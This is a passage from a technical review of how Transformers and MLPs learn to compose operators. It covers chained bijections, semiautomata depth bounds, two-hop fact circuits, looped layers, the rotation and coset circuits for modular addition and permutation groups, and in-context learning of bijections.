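It also lowers the loss from the start, a little with each entry the network learns. Progress towards composition may not lower the loss for a long time. Suppose a network applies the first of two bijections correctly but sends the result through the wrong second table. Its answer is no better than a guess, because bijections preserve errors. With a bijection and a permutation, half a solution helps. A network that had learned the symbol bijection but not the permutation could output one of the six correct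 symbols at random, which would be right 25% of the time instead of 10%. This would explain the contrast between the second and third rows of the table, though nobody has tested it on these networks.

The final strings also do not determine how the network should represent the intermediate symbol. It could swap its internal codes for 1 and 2 after the first step, read the swapped codes accordingly at the second, and give the same answers. To generalize, the network needs all the first-slot operators to use the same code. The network studied by Csordás and colleagues failed to do this, with two versions of the symbol 6. A trained probe is also better than the output-layer readout for detecting the intermediate symbol, which the readout can miss.

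If training is the obstacle, changes to training should help. Zhang and colleagues obtained correct answers on withheld pairs of additions, without intermediate results in the output, by starting from small weights. The GPT-2-type models of Chang and colleagues learned new combinations of two random maps, many of them only late in training. Random bijections in the operator task may be harder than either, but the failure at 2,000 chains occurred under one training procedure and doesn't establish a limit of the architecture.

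### How much depth a chain needs

Ramesh and colleagues conjecture that a network of moderate width (polynomial in the number of operators) needs a number of layers proportional to the length of the chain in the direct format. They think it has to compute every intermediate result in sequence. A single layer could do the task only by storing a separate table for each chain, which requires width that grows exponentially with chain length.

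A faster way is to combine the operators before applying them to any symbol. For the chain "B A A B" from the four-symbol example, the network merges the first two operators into one table and the last two into another in the first round, then merges these two tables in the second.

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, B then A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Second pair, A then B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
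| Whole chain | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To fill in the last row for input 2, the network finds 3 at position 2 of the first merged table, then 1 at position 3 of the second. Both merges in the first round happen at the same time, at different token positions. Each round halves the number of tables, so a chain of L operators takes about log₂ L rounds. For example, five operators become three tables, then two, then one. The data symbol can be treated as one more table, with the same value at every position, and six tables still take three rounds.

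Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that Transformers can compose maps from any set of maps on a finite set in a single pass, whether or not the maps are one-to-one. They describe the task as simulating a semiautomaton, a machine with finitely many states, where each input token moves it to a new state. The tokens correspond to operators and the states to symbols. For a chain of T tokens and a machine with Q states, the depth grows as log T, while the embedding dimension grows as Q and the MLP width as Q², both independent of T.

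The conjecture of Ramesh and colleagues is therefore false if the width may also grow with the number of symbols. The width must be allowed to grow this way because their own one-layer circuit needs a hidden unit for every pair of operator and symbol. Merging also removes the need to store an operator's table more than once, since the table can be part of the operator token's embedding. The layers then contain only a general procedure for chaining two tables.

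Composing a chain of five operators takes three layers with one method and five with the other. A 12-layer network is deep enough for either, so lack of depth cannot explain its failure.

Some families of operators need even less depth. If the only operators are "swap the two symbols" and "do nothing", one layer is enough, because attention can count the swaps and the MLP can check whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that constant depth is possible for every "solvable" semiautomaton, a class that excludes those containing all the permutations of five or more elements. The excluded ones have no constant-depth solution of polynomial width and logarithmic precision unless two complexity classes, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal, which is an open question with a conjectured answer of no. All 24 one-to-one tables on four symbols form a solvable group, whereas a large set of random tables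 on ten symbols almost certainly generates a non-solvable one. These bounds concern chains of growing length and say little about chains of five. (Solutions that rely on the structure of a particular group belong to the next section.)

The two methods would give different results in a patching experiment. On the prompt "A B x", a researcher overwrites the vector at B's position with the vector at D's position from the prompt "C D y", after the layer where merging would occur and before the data token attends to that position. If the network merges operators, the new vector encodes "C then D", and the output should be D(C(x)). If the network applies them one at a time at the data token's position, the new vector encodes only D, and the output should be D(A(x)).

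### Tracking permutations over 100 steps

Liu and colleagues also trained GPT-2-type networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using random sequences of 100 tokens. For every semiautomaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. One of the tasks was tracking all permutations of five elements, for which a network that applied one operator per layer would need 100 layers. The networks trained on at most a million sequences, too few to cover the possible inputs, so they did not memorize them.

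The training signal is probably the most important difference between this result and the failures on just two bijections. Liu and colleagues trained their networks to output the state after every token, so one sequence of 100 operators supplied the correct answers for chains of every length from 1 to 100. Unlike in the step-by-step format, the networks did not have to write each answer before computing the next, but they still received feedback on short chains. When Liu and colleagues hid more of the states during training, Transformers could fail to find a good solution, while LSTMs stayed accurate.

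Training was also unstable, and accuracy sometimes rose and then fell. Networks trained to track parity did worse on sequences with an unusual number of ones, as expected if they count the ones and have learned the parity only of familiar counts. They failed on longer sequences too. Having them write out the states, combined with a bias towards recent tokens, fixed both problems.

How the networks tracked the permutations of five elements remains unclear. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the networks merged tables in pairs, and they managed to interpret only a few simple models. In one of these, the operators move a marker one place left or right along a line with walls at both ends. Some attention heads had learned to find the marker's most recent contact with a wall, which matches a two-layer construction the researchers had designed for the task.

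### Training on short chains as well as long ones

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, analyzed mathematically why short chains help. Their task composes 2k permutations of N elements. Half of them, σ₁ to σ_k, are listed in the prompt and change from example to example. The other half, π₁ to π_k, are fixed and hidden, so the network has to learn them. The correct output is

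(σ_k ∘ π_k ∘ … ∘ σ₁ ∘ π₁)(x).

When k is a power of two, a Transformer with log₂ k + 1 attention layers and no MLPs can solve the task exactly. The prompt has one position for each step i and element j. In the first layer, this position attends to the entry for π_i(j) and copies its value, the element that j goes to in step i. The second layer looks up where that element goes in step i + 1, so the position covers two steps, and the third layer extends this to four. For k = 8, four layers are enough, whereas a network that handled one step per layer would need eight.

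Wang and colleagues studied how hard it is to learn these weights. Their learners obtain approximate averages over the training distribution, a common mathematical model of gradient descent. If all the examples have the full length k, either the number of queries for these averages or their precision must be exponential in k. By the usual conversion from precision to sample size, this means exponential computing time or exponentially many examples. The difficulty resembles the one suggested above for pairs of bijections, because getting one hidden permutation right does not help while the others are still random.

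The difficulty disappears when the training data include chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k. Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can then learn the task with a number of examples polynomial in N and k. This holds whether training moves from shorter chains to longer ones or mixes all lengths from the start.

This does not directly explain the results of Ramesh and colleagues. An exponential dependence on k matters little when k is 2, and their operators have names, whereas half of the permutations in this task are spelled out in the prompt. Their five-step training sets also included a few short chains. A random sample of 2,000 chains contains about 13 with one non-identity operator and about 100 with two. A direct-format experiment with a much larger share of short chains, withholding the same chains, would easily test whether their scarcity matters.

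### Operators stored in the weights and operators listed in the prompt

The permutations σ in this task differ from the operators of Ramesh and colleagues in where the network finds their tables. The network stores a named operator's table in its weights, and the prompt identifies the operator with one token. A sufficiently wide one-layer network could store every composition of two named operators. With 25 options per slot and ten symbols, that takes 6,250 entries. The network would be correct on every pair it had stored but would not generalize to withheld pairs.

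When the prompt lists the tables of two arbitrary functions f and g and asks for g(f(x)), the model can no longer feasibly memorize the answers, because almost every prompt contains new functions. Peng and colleagues proved in 2024 that a one-layer Transformer can solve this problem only if its embedding dimension grows as a power of the prompt's length. Their proof assumes that the network stores numbers with limited precision. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues removed this assumption in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025), showing that even with infinitely precise numbers, the embedding dimension, the number of heads or the size of the MLP has to grow.

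Kozachinskiy and colleagues base their argument on what a single attention layer can pass to the MLP. At the answering position, each head outputs a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums, with one term that depends on the part of the prompt listing f and another that depends on the part listing g. The MLP therefore receives the two tables as a few sums, and a small MLP cannot reconstruct from these which entry of g belongs to f(x). They turn this limitation into a bound by counting how many different patterns of answers one part of the prompt can produce when the other part varies.

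Two layers remove the obstacle because the first finds f(x) and the second uses this value as its query to find the right entry of g. Longer chains need more layers. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that, for any fixed L, no efficient L-layer decoder-only Transformer can compose L functions listed in this way. The proof applies to GPT-type models but not to Wang and colleagues' network, in which every position can attend to every other.

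### Circuits for two-step facts

Questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" also require composition in one pass. The relation "performer of" leads from the song to John Lennon, and "spouse of" leads from him to Yoko Ono. Here, relations are operators, entities are symbols, and each fact is one entry in an operator's table. John Lennon is the intermediate value, known in this literature as the bridge entity.

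In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers on an artificial dataset with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts. The training data contained every fact on its own and 273,600 two-step questions. They kept 5% of the facts out of the two-step training questions. One test used new combinations of the remaining facts, and a harder test combined only the facts they had kept out.

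An ordinary eight-layer Transformer eventually passed the first test but never scored above zero on the second. Boshi Wang and colleagues had found the same pattern in a 2024 study of grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Kohli and colleagues used the output-layer readout to see where the two entities appear. On the second test, the network could still find the bridge entity but failed at the second step. They explain that nothing in training required the network to store the held-out facts in its deeper layers, where the second step takes place.

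This is the problem of repeated storage, which fits the data in this setting. The held-out facts resemble an operator that the network has never seen in the second slot. The first test resembles the in-order chains of Ramesh and colleagues, but in this test an ordinary Transformer succeeded without writing out the intermediate value. It had practised every individual step, which the direct-format networks had hardly done, and it had trained for a very long time.

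### Using the same layers several times

If the problem is that the deeper layers lack a copy of the fact, a network that reuses the same layers should avoid the problem. Kohli and colleagues tested this by repeatedly running a block of four layers with the same weights, feeding its output back in as input. With one pass through the block, the network failed the harder test, as expected. With two passes, it began to succeed after about 7,000 epochs of training, and with four, after about 2,000.

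The network learned in three stages. It first memorized the training questions, and the readout found correct answers without reliably finding the bridge entity. Later, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on new combinations of practised facts. The network succeeded on the held-out facts last, long after it had fitted the training set and when its accuracy on the new combinations was already nearly perfect.

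For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities and ten relations, with a permutation-based constraint that appears to make each relation a bijection. The task is then very close to the direct format, except that the data token comes before the operators. They started with short chains and added the next length whenever accuracy reached 95%.

| Passes in training | Layers in effect | Longest chain learned | Longest chain solved with extra passes at test time |
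|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 13 | 17 |
| 8 | 32 | 16 | 24 |

These networks used about two layers for each step. A network that merged tables in pairs would need only four rounds for 16 steps, so these networks probably apply the operators one after another. Merging would also take a lot of capacity with 200 entities, since a single vector would have to hold a table of 200 entries.

A network with a variable number of passes took more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four operators, but needed very few more steps to reach 19. Kohli and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is discovering the rule, and that extending it afterward is quick. This agrees with the view that optimization is the main obstacle in the direct format.

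Extra passes increase the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong answer up to a peak, after which each further pass reduces it. The peak is lower for longer chains, so the model still cannot compose very long ones.

Sharing weights is also not enough in every task. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a standard Transformer with shared layers and a specially designed one on fully parenthesized expressions, such as ((2 + 3) * 4) modulo 10, with one or two levels of nesting. On arithmetic, the best-fitting standard networks with learned position codes fell from 100% accuracy at two levels to chance level, 10%, at three. The specially designed network was correct on every test expression with 3 to 30 levels.

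The two studies differ in their training data. Kohli and colleagues trained their networks on chains of a dozen or more steps before testing them on longer ones, and two levels of nesting may be too few to learn from. Ito and colleagues also built into their layer a way to select the operation due at each pass, which a standard network has to learn. The layer counts the parentheses, finds the innermost expressions and lets attention act only within them.

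An operator network with shared layers has the same requirement. In the construction of Ramesh and colleagues, the first layer attends to the first operator and the second layer to the second. If all the layers are identical, the network stores each table only once, but it has to carry a record of how far along the chain it is. The prompts of Kohli and colleagues make this easier because the bridge entity appears at the position of the first relation and the answer at the position of the second, so the computation can move one token to the right with each step. In the prompts of Ramesh and colleagues, the data tokens come after all the operators, so the network would have to track its progress in some other way.

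## Operators that form a group

In the tasks so far, an operator acts on a symbol or a string, but a related task contains only operators. The network receives two operators and must name the single operator equivalent to applying one after the other. In the four-symbol example, the answer to "B A" would be the name of the table that sends 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 1, 3 and 0. Four symbols have 24 one-to-one tables, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 such questions.

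Every answer in this task is also a possible input, so the answers constrain one another, and a network can use these constraints to answer questions that were absent from training. Researchers know in some detail how small networks do this for addition modulo a prime, but two teams studying the same kind of network on permutations reached different conclusions.

### Groups, representations and cosets

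Like the operator families of Ramesh and colleagues, the 24 tables form a group: composing any two gives one of the 24, one table changes nothing, and each has an inverse. Mathematicians call this group S₄. The operators "add 0", "add 1" (A), "add 2" and "add 3" form a subgroup. Composing them is the same as adding modulo 4, so "add 3, then add 2" is equivalent to "add 1".

A representation assigns a matrix ρ(F) to each element F so that composing operators corresponds to multiplying their matrices: ρ(F∘G) = ρ(F)ρ(G). The simplest useful representation of S₄ uses 1×1 matrices. Any table can be built from swaps of two symbols, and the number of swaps needed for a given table is either always even or always odd. The representation assigns +1 to even tables and −1 to odd ones. B is one swap and A takes three, so both get −1, and "B then A" gets (−1)(−1) = +1.

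The sign alone cannot identify a table, but larger matrices can. A 4 × 4 permutation matrix moves four coordinates as the table moves the symbols. All these matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so that direction does not help distinguish the tables. Removing it leaves the 3 × 3 "standard" representation. If the four symbols sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, every table corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way. This representation is irreducible, meaning that it cannot be split into smaller ones.

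A coset is the set made by composing every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. For example, six of the 24 tables leave 3 where it is, and they form a subgroup. Applying A after each of the six gives tables that all send 3 to 0, and applying A first gives tables that all send 2 to 3. Each kind of coset divides the 24 tables into four sets of six according to a single fact, such as where 3 goes.

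### Addition as rotation

To add modulo 4, place the numbers on a circle, 90° apart, and describe each by its cosine and sine:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(90°·n) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| sin(90°·n) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Take 3 + 2. The embedding turns 3 into (0, −1) and 2 into (−1, 0). With w = 90°, the angle-addition formulas give the position of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0·(−1) − (−1)·0 = 0

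sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = (−1)·(−1) + 0·0 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, the position of the number 1. To produce scores for the output tokens, the network rotates this point back by each candidate c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The candidates 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 0, 1, 0 and −1, so the answer is 1. Each score is a weighted sum of two numbers the network already has, so an output matrix can compute the scores. The cosines and sines are also the entries of a 2 × 2 rotation matrix, so the method uses a representation of the group.

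The difficult step is the angle-addition formula, which multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Neurons add their inputs and then apply a nonlinear function. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, summarize a solution that Yip and colleagues found in trained networks. If the two inputs have angles x and y, a neuron with phase φ receives

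cos(x+φ) + cos(y+φ) = 2 cos((x−y)/2) cos((x+y)/2 + φ),

which already contains the sum of the angles. The network applies ReLU and adds up many such neurons with different phases, using output weights cos(z+2φ) for a candidate at angle z. The total is approximately proportional to |cos((x−y)/2)| cos(x+y−z), which is highest when z is the sum.

The first factor is a weakness because it is zero when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. Modulo 4, the inputs cancel out in both 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, so every neuron receives zero, although the answers are 2 and 0. With an odd modulus, two numbers are never exactly opposite, but they can come close. Networks work around this problem by using several circles, with the numbers spaced at a different interval on each.

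### The circuit for addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the rotation method in a one-layer Transformer with four attention heads and 512 hidden units. The prompt was "a b =", and the training set contained 30% of the 12,769 (113²) pairs. The network soon fitted these pairs but got most of the others wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs then rose to nearly 100%, in another case of grokking.

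On a circle with frequency k, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × kn/113. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score 1 and the next-highest score would be cos(360°/113) ≈ 0.998. With all five frequencies at equal strength, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6, because the five waves all peak together only at the correct answer.

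Nanda and colleagues checked each step of the algorithm. The map from hidden units to output scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Along these directions, the cosine and sine of the summed angle explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the other components were slightly harmful noise.

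Attention does more here than in the select-then-apply circuit. Two of the four heads approximately compute products of sines and cosines, and their attention weights vary with the numbers in the prompt. The earlier proof that the MLP must perform the nonlinear computation relies on constant attention weights, so it doesn't apply to this network.

The method also differs from a lookup table because the embedding of 3 contains the rotation itself, as ten numbers that work with any other input, rather than a label that picks out a row. This is why the network could answer nearly 9,000 pairs that were not in its training data. A table with one hidden unit per pair would also need 12,769 units, 25 times as many as the network had.

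*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network and confirms by intervening on the weights that the frequencies matter. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews findings that one-layer Transformers use far fewer frequencies than one-layer MLPs, and that different training settings can produce qualitatively different circuits.

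### Do networks multiply matrices?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use the same method for every finite group, with other matrices in place of rotations. The network looks up the matrices ρ(F) and ρ(G) and multiplies them. To score each candidate C, it multiplies the product by ρ(C⁻¹) and takes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), which is largest when C is correct.

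With 4 × 4 permutation matrices, the trace counts the symbols that the candidate and the correct answer send to the same place. If the correct answer is "B then A", the candidate "B then A" scores 4, A scores 2, "A then B" scores 1 and B scores 0. In the standard representation, each score is one lower.

Chughtai and colleagues' main network, an MLP with one hidden layer and a separate embedding for each input, learned to compose the 120 permutations of five symbols, the group S₅. Its output scores were largely a mixture of the traces of two representations, the sign and the 4 × 4 standard representation, which accounted for 84.8% of the variance. The embeddings contained almost nothing else. Chughtai and colleagues could also recover the matrix of the product from the hidden layer. This matrix accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons that handle the standard representation,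 but removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the parts of the hidden layer's activity that depend on a single input made no difference.

They found similar patterns in MLPs and Transformers trained on seven groups, with four random seeds for each combination. However, which representations the networks used, and how many, varied between seeds, even with the same architecture and data. They took this as evidence that the networks all share one algorithm but not its components, and that studying a single network is therefore not enough.

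### Do networks sort permutations into cosets?

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks of the same design on S₅ and on the 720 permutations of six symbols. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the one-entry sign matrices. In their account, each neuron uses cosets to test one fact about the answer.

A simplified version for the four-symbol example needs 16 neurons, one for every pair of symbols i and j. The symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the values 3, 1, −1 and −3. The first operator sends i to some middle symbol. The second operator is one-to-one, so it sends exactly one symbol to j. The composition sends i to j exactly when these two symbols are the same. The neuron's input is the value of one minus the value of the other, so it does not fire if they match. If it fires, the composition cannot send i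 to j, and the neuron lowers the scores of all six tables that send i to j.

For "B then A", the neurons have these activations:

| | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 goes | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 goes | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 goes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 goes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct table sends 0 to 2, 1 to 1, 2 to 3 and 3 to 0, so its penalty is 0. "A then B" sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 2, and gets a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. Every wrong table gets a penalty because it mismatches the middle symbols, so at least one of them is paired with a symbol of lower value. The same 16 neurons handle all 576 questions. Unlike the lookup table, this circuit depends on the operators being one-to-one.

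Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's input varies within the cosets of a subgroup, relative to its overall variance. They tried every subgroup (S₅ has 156). In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, this ratio was below 1 for over 99% of the neurons. For the vast majority it was below one in a million, so their inputs were practically constant within each coset. Removing the neurons with a ratio of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

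They then altered the S₅ networks to test specific predictions:

| Change | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The last change even reduced the loss, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this improvement, because a neuron with an absolute value activation fires for every mismatch instead of only half. Stander and colleagues say the matrix multiplication account does not predict it.

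They also reinterpreted the evidence for matrices. In the four-symbol example, the trace counts the symbols that two tables send to the same place, and each such symbol corresponds to a coset that contains both tables. A network that counts shared cosets will therefore produce scores that look like traces. The matrix recovered from the hidden layer is open to a similar objection, because each entry of a permutation matrix records whether i goes to j, which is what the coset neurons detect.

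### An account that combines the two

Wu and colleagues trained 100 more networks on S₅ and confirmed both teams' measurements. Each neuron's weights come from a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and are nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had reported. Together, these properties imply a more specific structure.

For four symbols, a tetrahedron illustrates this structure. Each corner has a position along a fixed arrow drawn from the centre. When a table moves the corners, the network computes the new position of one corner along the arrow. This position has only four possible values, one for each place the corner can go, so the neuron's input is constant on cosets. The values 3, 1, −1 and −3 in the 16-neuron circuit are one possible set of such positions. The weights therefore contain the matrices, but the network uses them only to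 move a few points and never multiplies two of them in full.

Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set, and write the resulting circuit as

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′),

where x and y are the inputs, z is a candidate answer, a is the arrow, and the sum runs over all pairs of points b and b′. If all the neurons of a circuit share the same arrow, the score depends only on how the candidate differs from the correct answer. The circuit then works equally well for every pair of inputs.

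This account also explains why networks learn the standard representation of S₅ much more often than the other irreducible representation with 4 × 4 matrices, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest set of points has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

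To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove a lower limit on a network's accuracy. They constructed an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculated the margin by which its correct answer outscores the alternatives. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must also answer correctly. The aim is similar to ARC's, but the result is a guaranteed minimum instead of an estimate.

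The combined account yielded a proof of at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to test every input. The coset account alone yielded no lower bound above 0% for any of them. For about half of the networks, the combined account also yielded no bound above 0%, although their true accuracy was essentially perfect. Many of these networks did deviate from the account, because the arrow differed between neurons or some pairs of points were missing. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

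A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal idea into a proof involves choices, some of which may have been needlessly pessimistic. A successful interventional test can also be weak evidence for an explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and got similar results. The interventions had shown that a cancellation between the two inputs matters, which is true of more than one circuit.

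The dispute therefore arose because both accounts of the same weights were incomplete. Each team described individual neurons correctly but did not fully explain how the neurons combine to produce the right answer. Most of the tests also checked predictions that both accounts share, such as the pattern of output scores or the damage from removing the main components. The useful tests were those that one account could fail while the other passed. Even so, researchers needed a detailed mathematical description to discover that half of the networks were doing something slightly different.

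### Products of more than two elements

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the task to products of k elements and asked in what order a network learns the representations. They analyzed networks with one hidden layer and extremely small initial weights, in which each neuron adds its inputs and applies a polynomial of degree k. They proved that these networks learn one irreducible representation (or a pair of complex conjugates) at a time, assuming that neurons keep the representation they first settle on. The loss stays flat before each is learned, then drops sharply.

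The order depends on how the inputs are encoded. If every element has its own input unit and the representations are real, a representation with n × n matrices has priority 1/n^((k−1)/2) for a product of k elements. The sign representation of S₅ has twice the priority of a 4 × 4 representation for products of two elements, but 16 times the priority for products of five. Representations with smaller matrices come first, and their advantage grows with the length of the product. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that this is why Chughtai and colleagues, who studied products of two elements, found no strict order.

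These networks need many more neurons for longer products. Two neurons that square their inputs can multiply two numbers, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. For a product of k numbers, the same method needs 2ᵏ neurons to cancel the unwanted terms. With a simple power as the nonlinearity, the construction for addition modulo 113 uses 336 hidden units for two numbers and 5,376 for five. Marchetti and colleagues proved that this exponential growth is unavoidable in general.

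Deeper and recurrent networks avoid it by multiplying two elements at a time. Marchetti and colleagues constructed such solutions but did not prove that training finds them. They saw partial signs of such a solution in trained recurrent networks, whose weights separated into blocks that matched the representations.

### Reusing an addition circuit

The rotation circuit can also be part of a larger computation. The two-layer Transformer of Exoo and colleagues has to find the value of b before it can compute a sum such as b + 19 in a modulo-59 prompt.

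The training data left out two kinds of combination. About 30% of the number pairs never appeared in any form, so if 1 + 3 was left out, so was c + 3 with c = 1. Certain variables also never appeared in certain positions. For example, b could be the second term of a sum but not the first. The network correctly answered 99.4% of questions with left-out number pairs and 99.6% of those with variables in new positions.

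In the first layer, attention copies each variable's name to the position of the number that follows it, and copies the two terms of the sum to the "=" sign. In the second layer, attention at the "=" sign uses any variable names copied there to find the matching numbers. The MLP then adds the numbers. Its preactivations are sums of cosines, as in the rotation circuit. The vector that enters the MLP is nearly the same whether the numbers appear in the sum directly or through variables, so the same addition circuit handles both cases.

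The network succeeds on new combinations because the addition circuit never receives the variable names in a form that affects the sum. The network learned to add plain numbers first, then to look up variables, and improved on the hardest withheld cases last. The result covers only one lookup followed by one addition, and does not show that a network could chain several additions in the same way.

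### When training favours structure over a table

Networks can memorize the training pairs in all these tasks, and they often do so first. Nanda and colleagues tracked the shift from memorization to the rotation circuit by measuring the loss with and without the five key frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network relied on memorized answers. Over the next 8,000, it relied increasingly on the rotation circuit for its training answers, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy rose only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when weight decay had removed most of the memorization.

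In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without assuming any particular algorithm. They studied addition modulo 113 and composition in S₅, among other tasks, and examined the final linear layer separately from the rest of the network. The internal representation improved gradually from early in training, while the final layer quickly adapted to the training examples but did poorly on others for a long time.

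In the modular addition experiments, Nanda and colleagues had to train the network much longer before it generalized when they used less weight decay, and it did not generalize at all without weight decay or another form of regularization. They attribute this to the rotation circuit solving the task with smaller weights than a memorized table. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that strong weight decay and small initial weights favoured the rule.

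Generalization also depends on the amount of training data. Exoo and colleagues found that their network needed about a quarter of all number pairs to generalize to the rest within 30,000 training steps. It also needed at least one question with two variables for every five with none. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough pairs, the delay disappeared, and the losses on trained and new pairs fell together.

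These conditions apply to tasks whose operators are related to one another. The random symbol bijections of Ramesh and colleagues have much less structure for a network to exploit. They also belong to a group, but it has more than 3.6 million elements, and the network is trained on only about 20 of them. The chance that some pair of those 20 combines to give another of the 20 is roughly 0.2%, so a network that has learned some of the tables still has to learn each of the others entry by entry.

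## Operators defined by examples in the prompt

In the standard task, a network can store each operator in its weights. In other experiments, the operator changes from prompt to prompt, and the network has to infer it from examples or a definition. In the four-symbol example, a prompt might list the pairs 0 1, 1 0 and 2 2, then ask about 3. B is the only one-to-one table that fits these pairs, so the answer is 3. If the prompt listed pairs from A instead, the answer would be 0. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network adapts to the prompt while its weights stay fixed.

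A network could store all 24 tables for four symbols and use the examples to pick one. But there are 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tables for twenty symbols, too many to store, so the network needs a general procedure for reading a table from the prompt.

*On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) uses chains in which every operator is written out in the prompt. Each operator is a random bijection from the two-character strings of one alphabet to those of the next, so its table has n² entries if each alphabet has n characters. A circular shift of the string changes which characters form a pair. Without this shift, each output character would depend on only two input characters, however long the chain.

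### Predicting the outputs of an unknown bijection

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) studies the simplest version of the task. Each sequence contains input-output pairs from a new random bijection on V = 20 symbols, and the network predicts each output before seeing it. The network is a Transformer with about 2.7 million parameters and six layers of six attention heads each. It was trained on at most 9.6 million sequences, so it saw only a negligible share of the possible bijections.

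Until an input has appeared with its output, no network can know the answer, but some answers are already impossible. Suppose the network has seen k − 1 different inputs. The other V − k + 1 inputs must go one-to-one to the V − k + 1 unused outputs, which (V − k + 1)! bijections do. Of these, (V − k)! send the k-th input to any particular unused output. All bijections are equally likely, so the probability of each unused output is

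(V − k)! / (V − k + 1)! = 1/(V − k + 1),

and the probability of each used output is zero. The uncertainty of this prediction, its entropy, is log₂(V − k + 1) bits.

| Query (k) | Unused outputs | Probability of each | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 4.32 |
| 2 | 19 | 5.3% | 4.25 |
| 11 | 10 | 10% | 3.32 |
| 17 | 4 | 25% | 2.00 |
| 19 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |

The paper describes a drop of one bit with each new pair, but the first pair removes only 0.07 bits. If the operators were random maps that didn't have to be one-to-one, earlier pairs would give no information about a new input, and every prediction would stay at 5%.

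On 2,000 new bijections, the entropy of the Transformer's predictions differed from the ideal by 0.003 bits on average. A separate comparison of architectures in the same paper gives 0.007. Matching entropy is not quite enough, since a network could be equally uncertain about the wrong symbols. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal prediction, which was about 0.0008 nats for new inputs and below 0.000001 for repeated ones. (Their formal description of the task rules out repeated inputs, but their results include some.)

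The result for new inputs is weaker evidence of learning the operator than it seems. The ideal prediction depends only on which outputs have already appeared, so a network could match it without storing which input went with which output. Agarwal and colleagues explain in this way how an LSTM came within 0.009 bits of the ideal. Repeated inputs are a better test because predicting their outputs requires storing the pairs. A separate recall task with 16 random pairs and 256 possible answers also requires this, and on it the Transformer scored 100% and the LSTM 0.5%, about the level of guessing.

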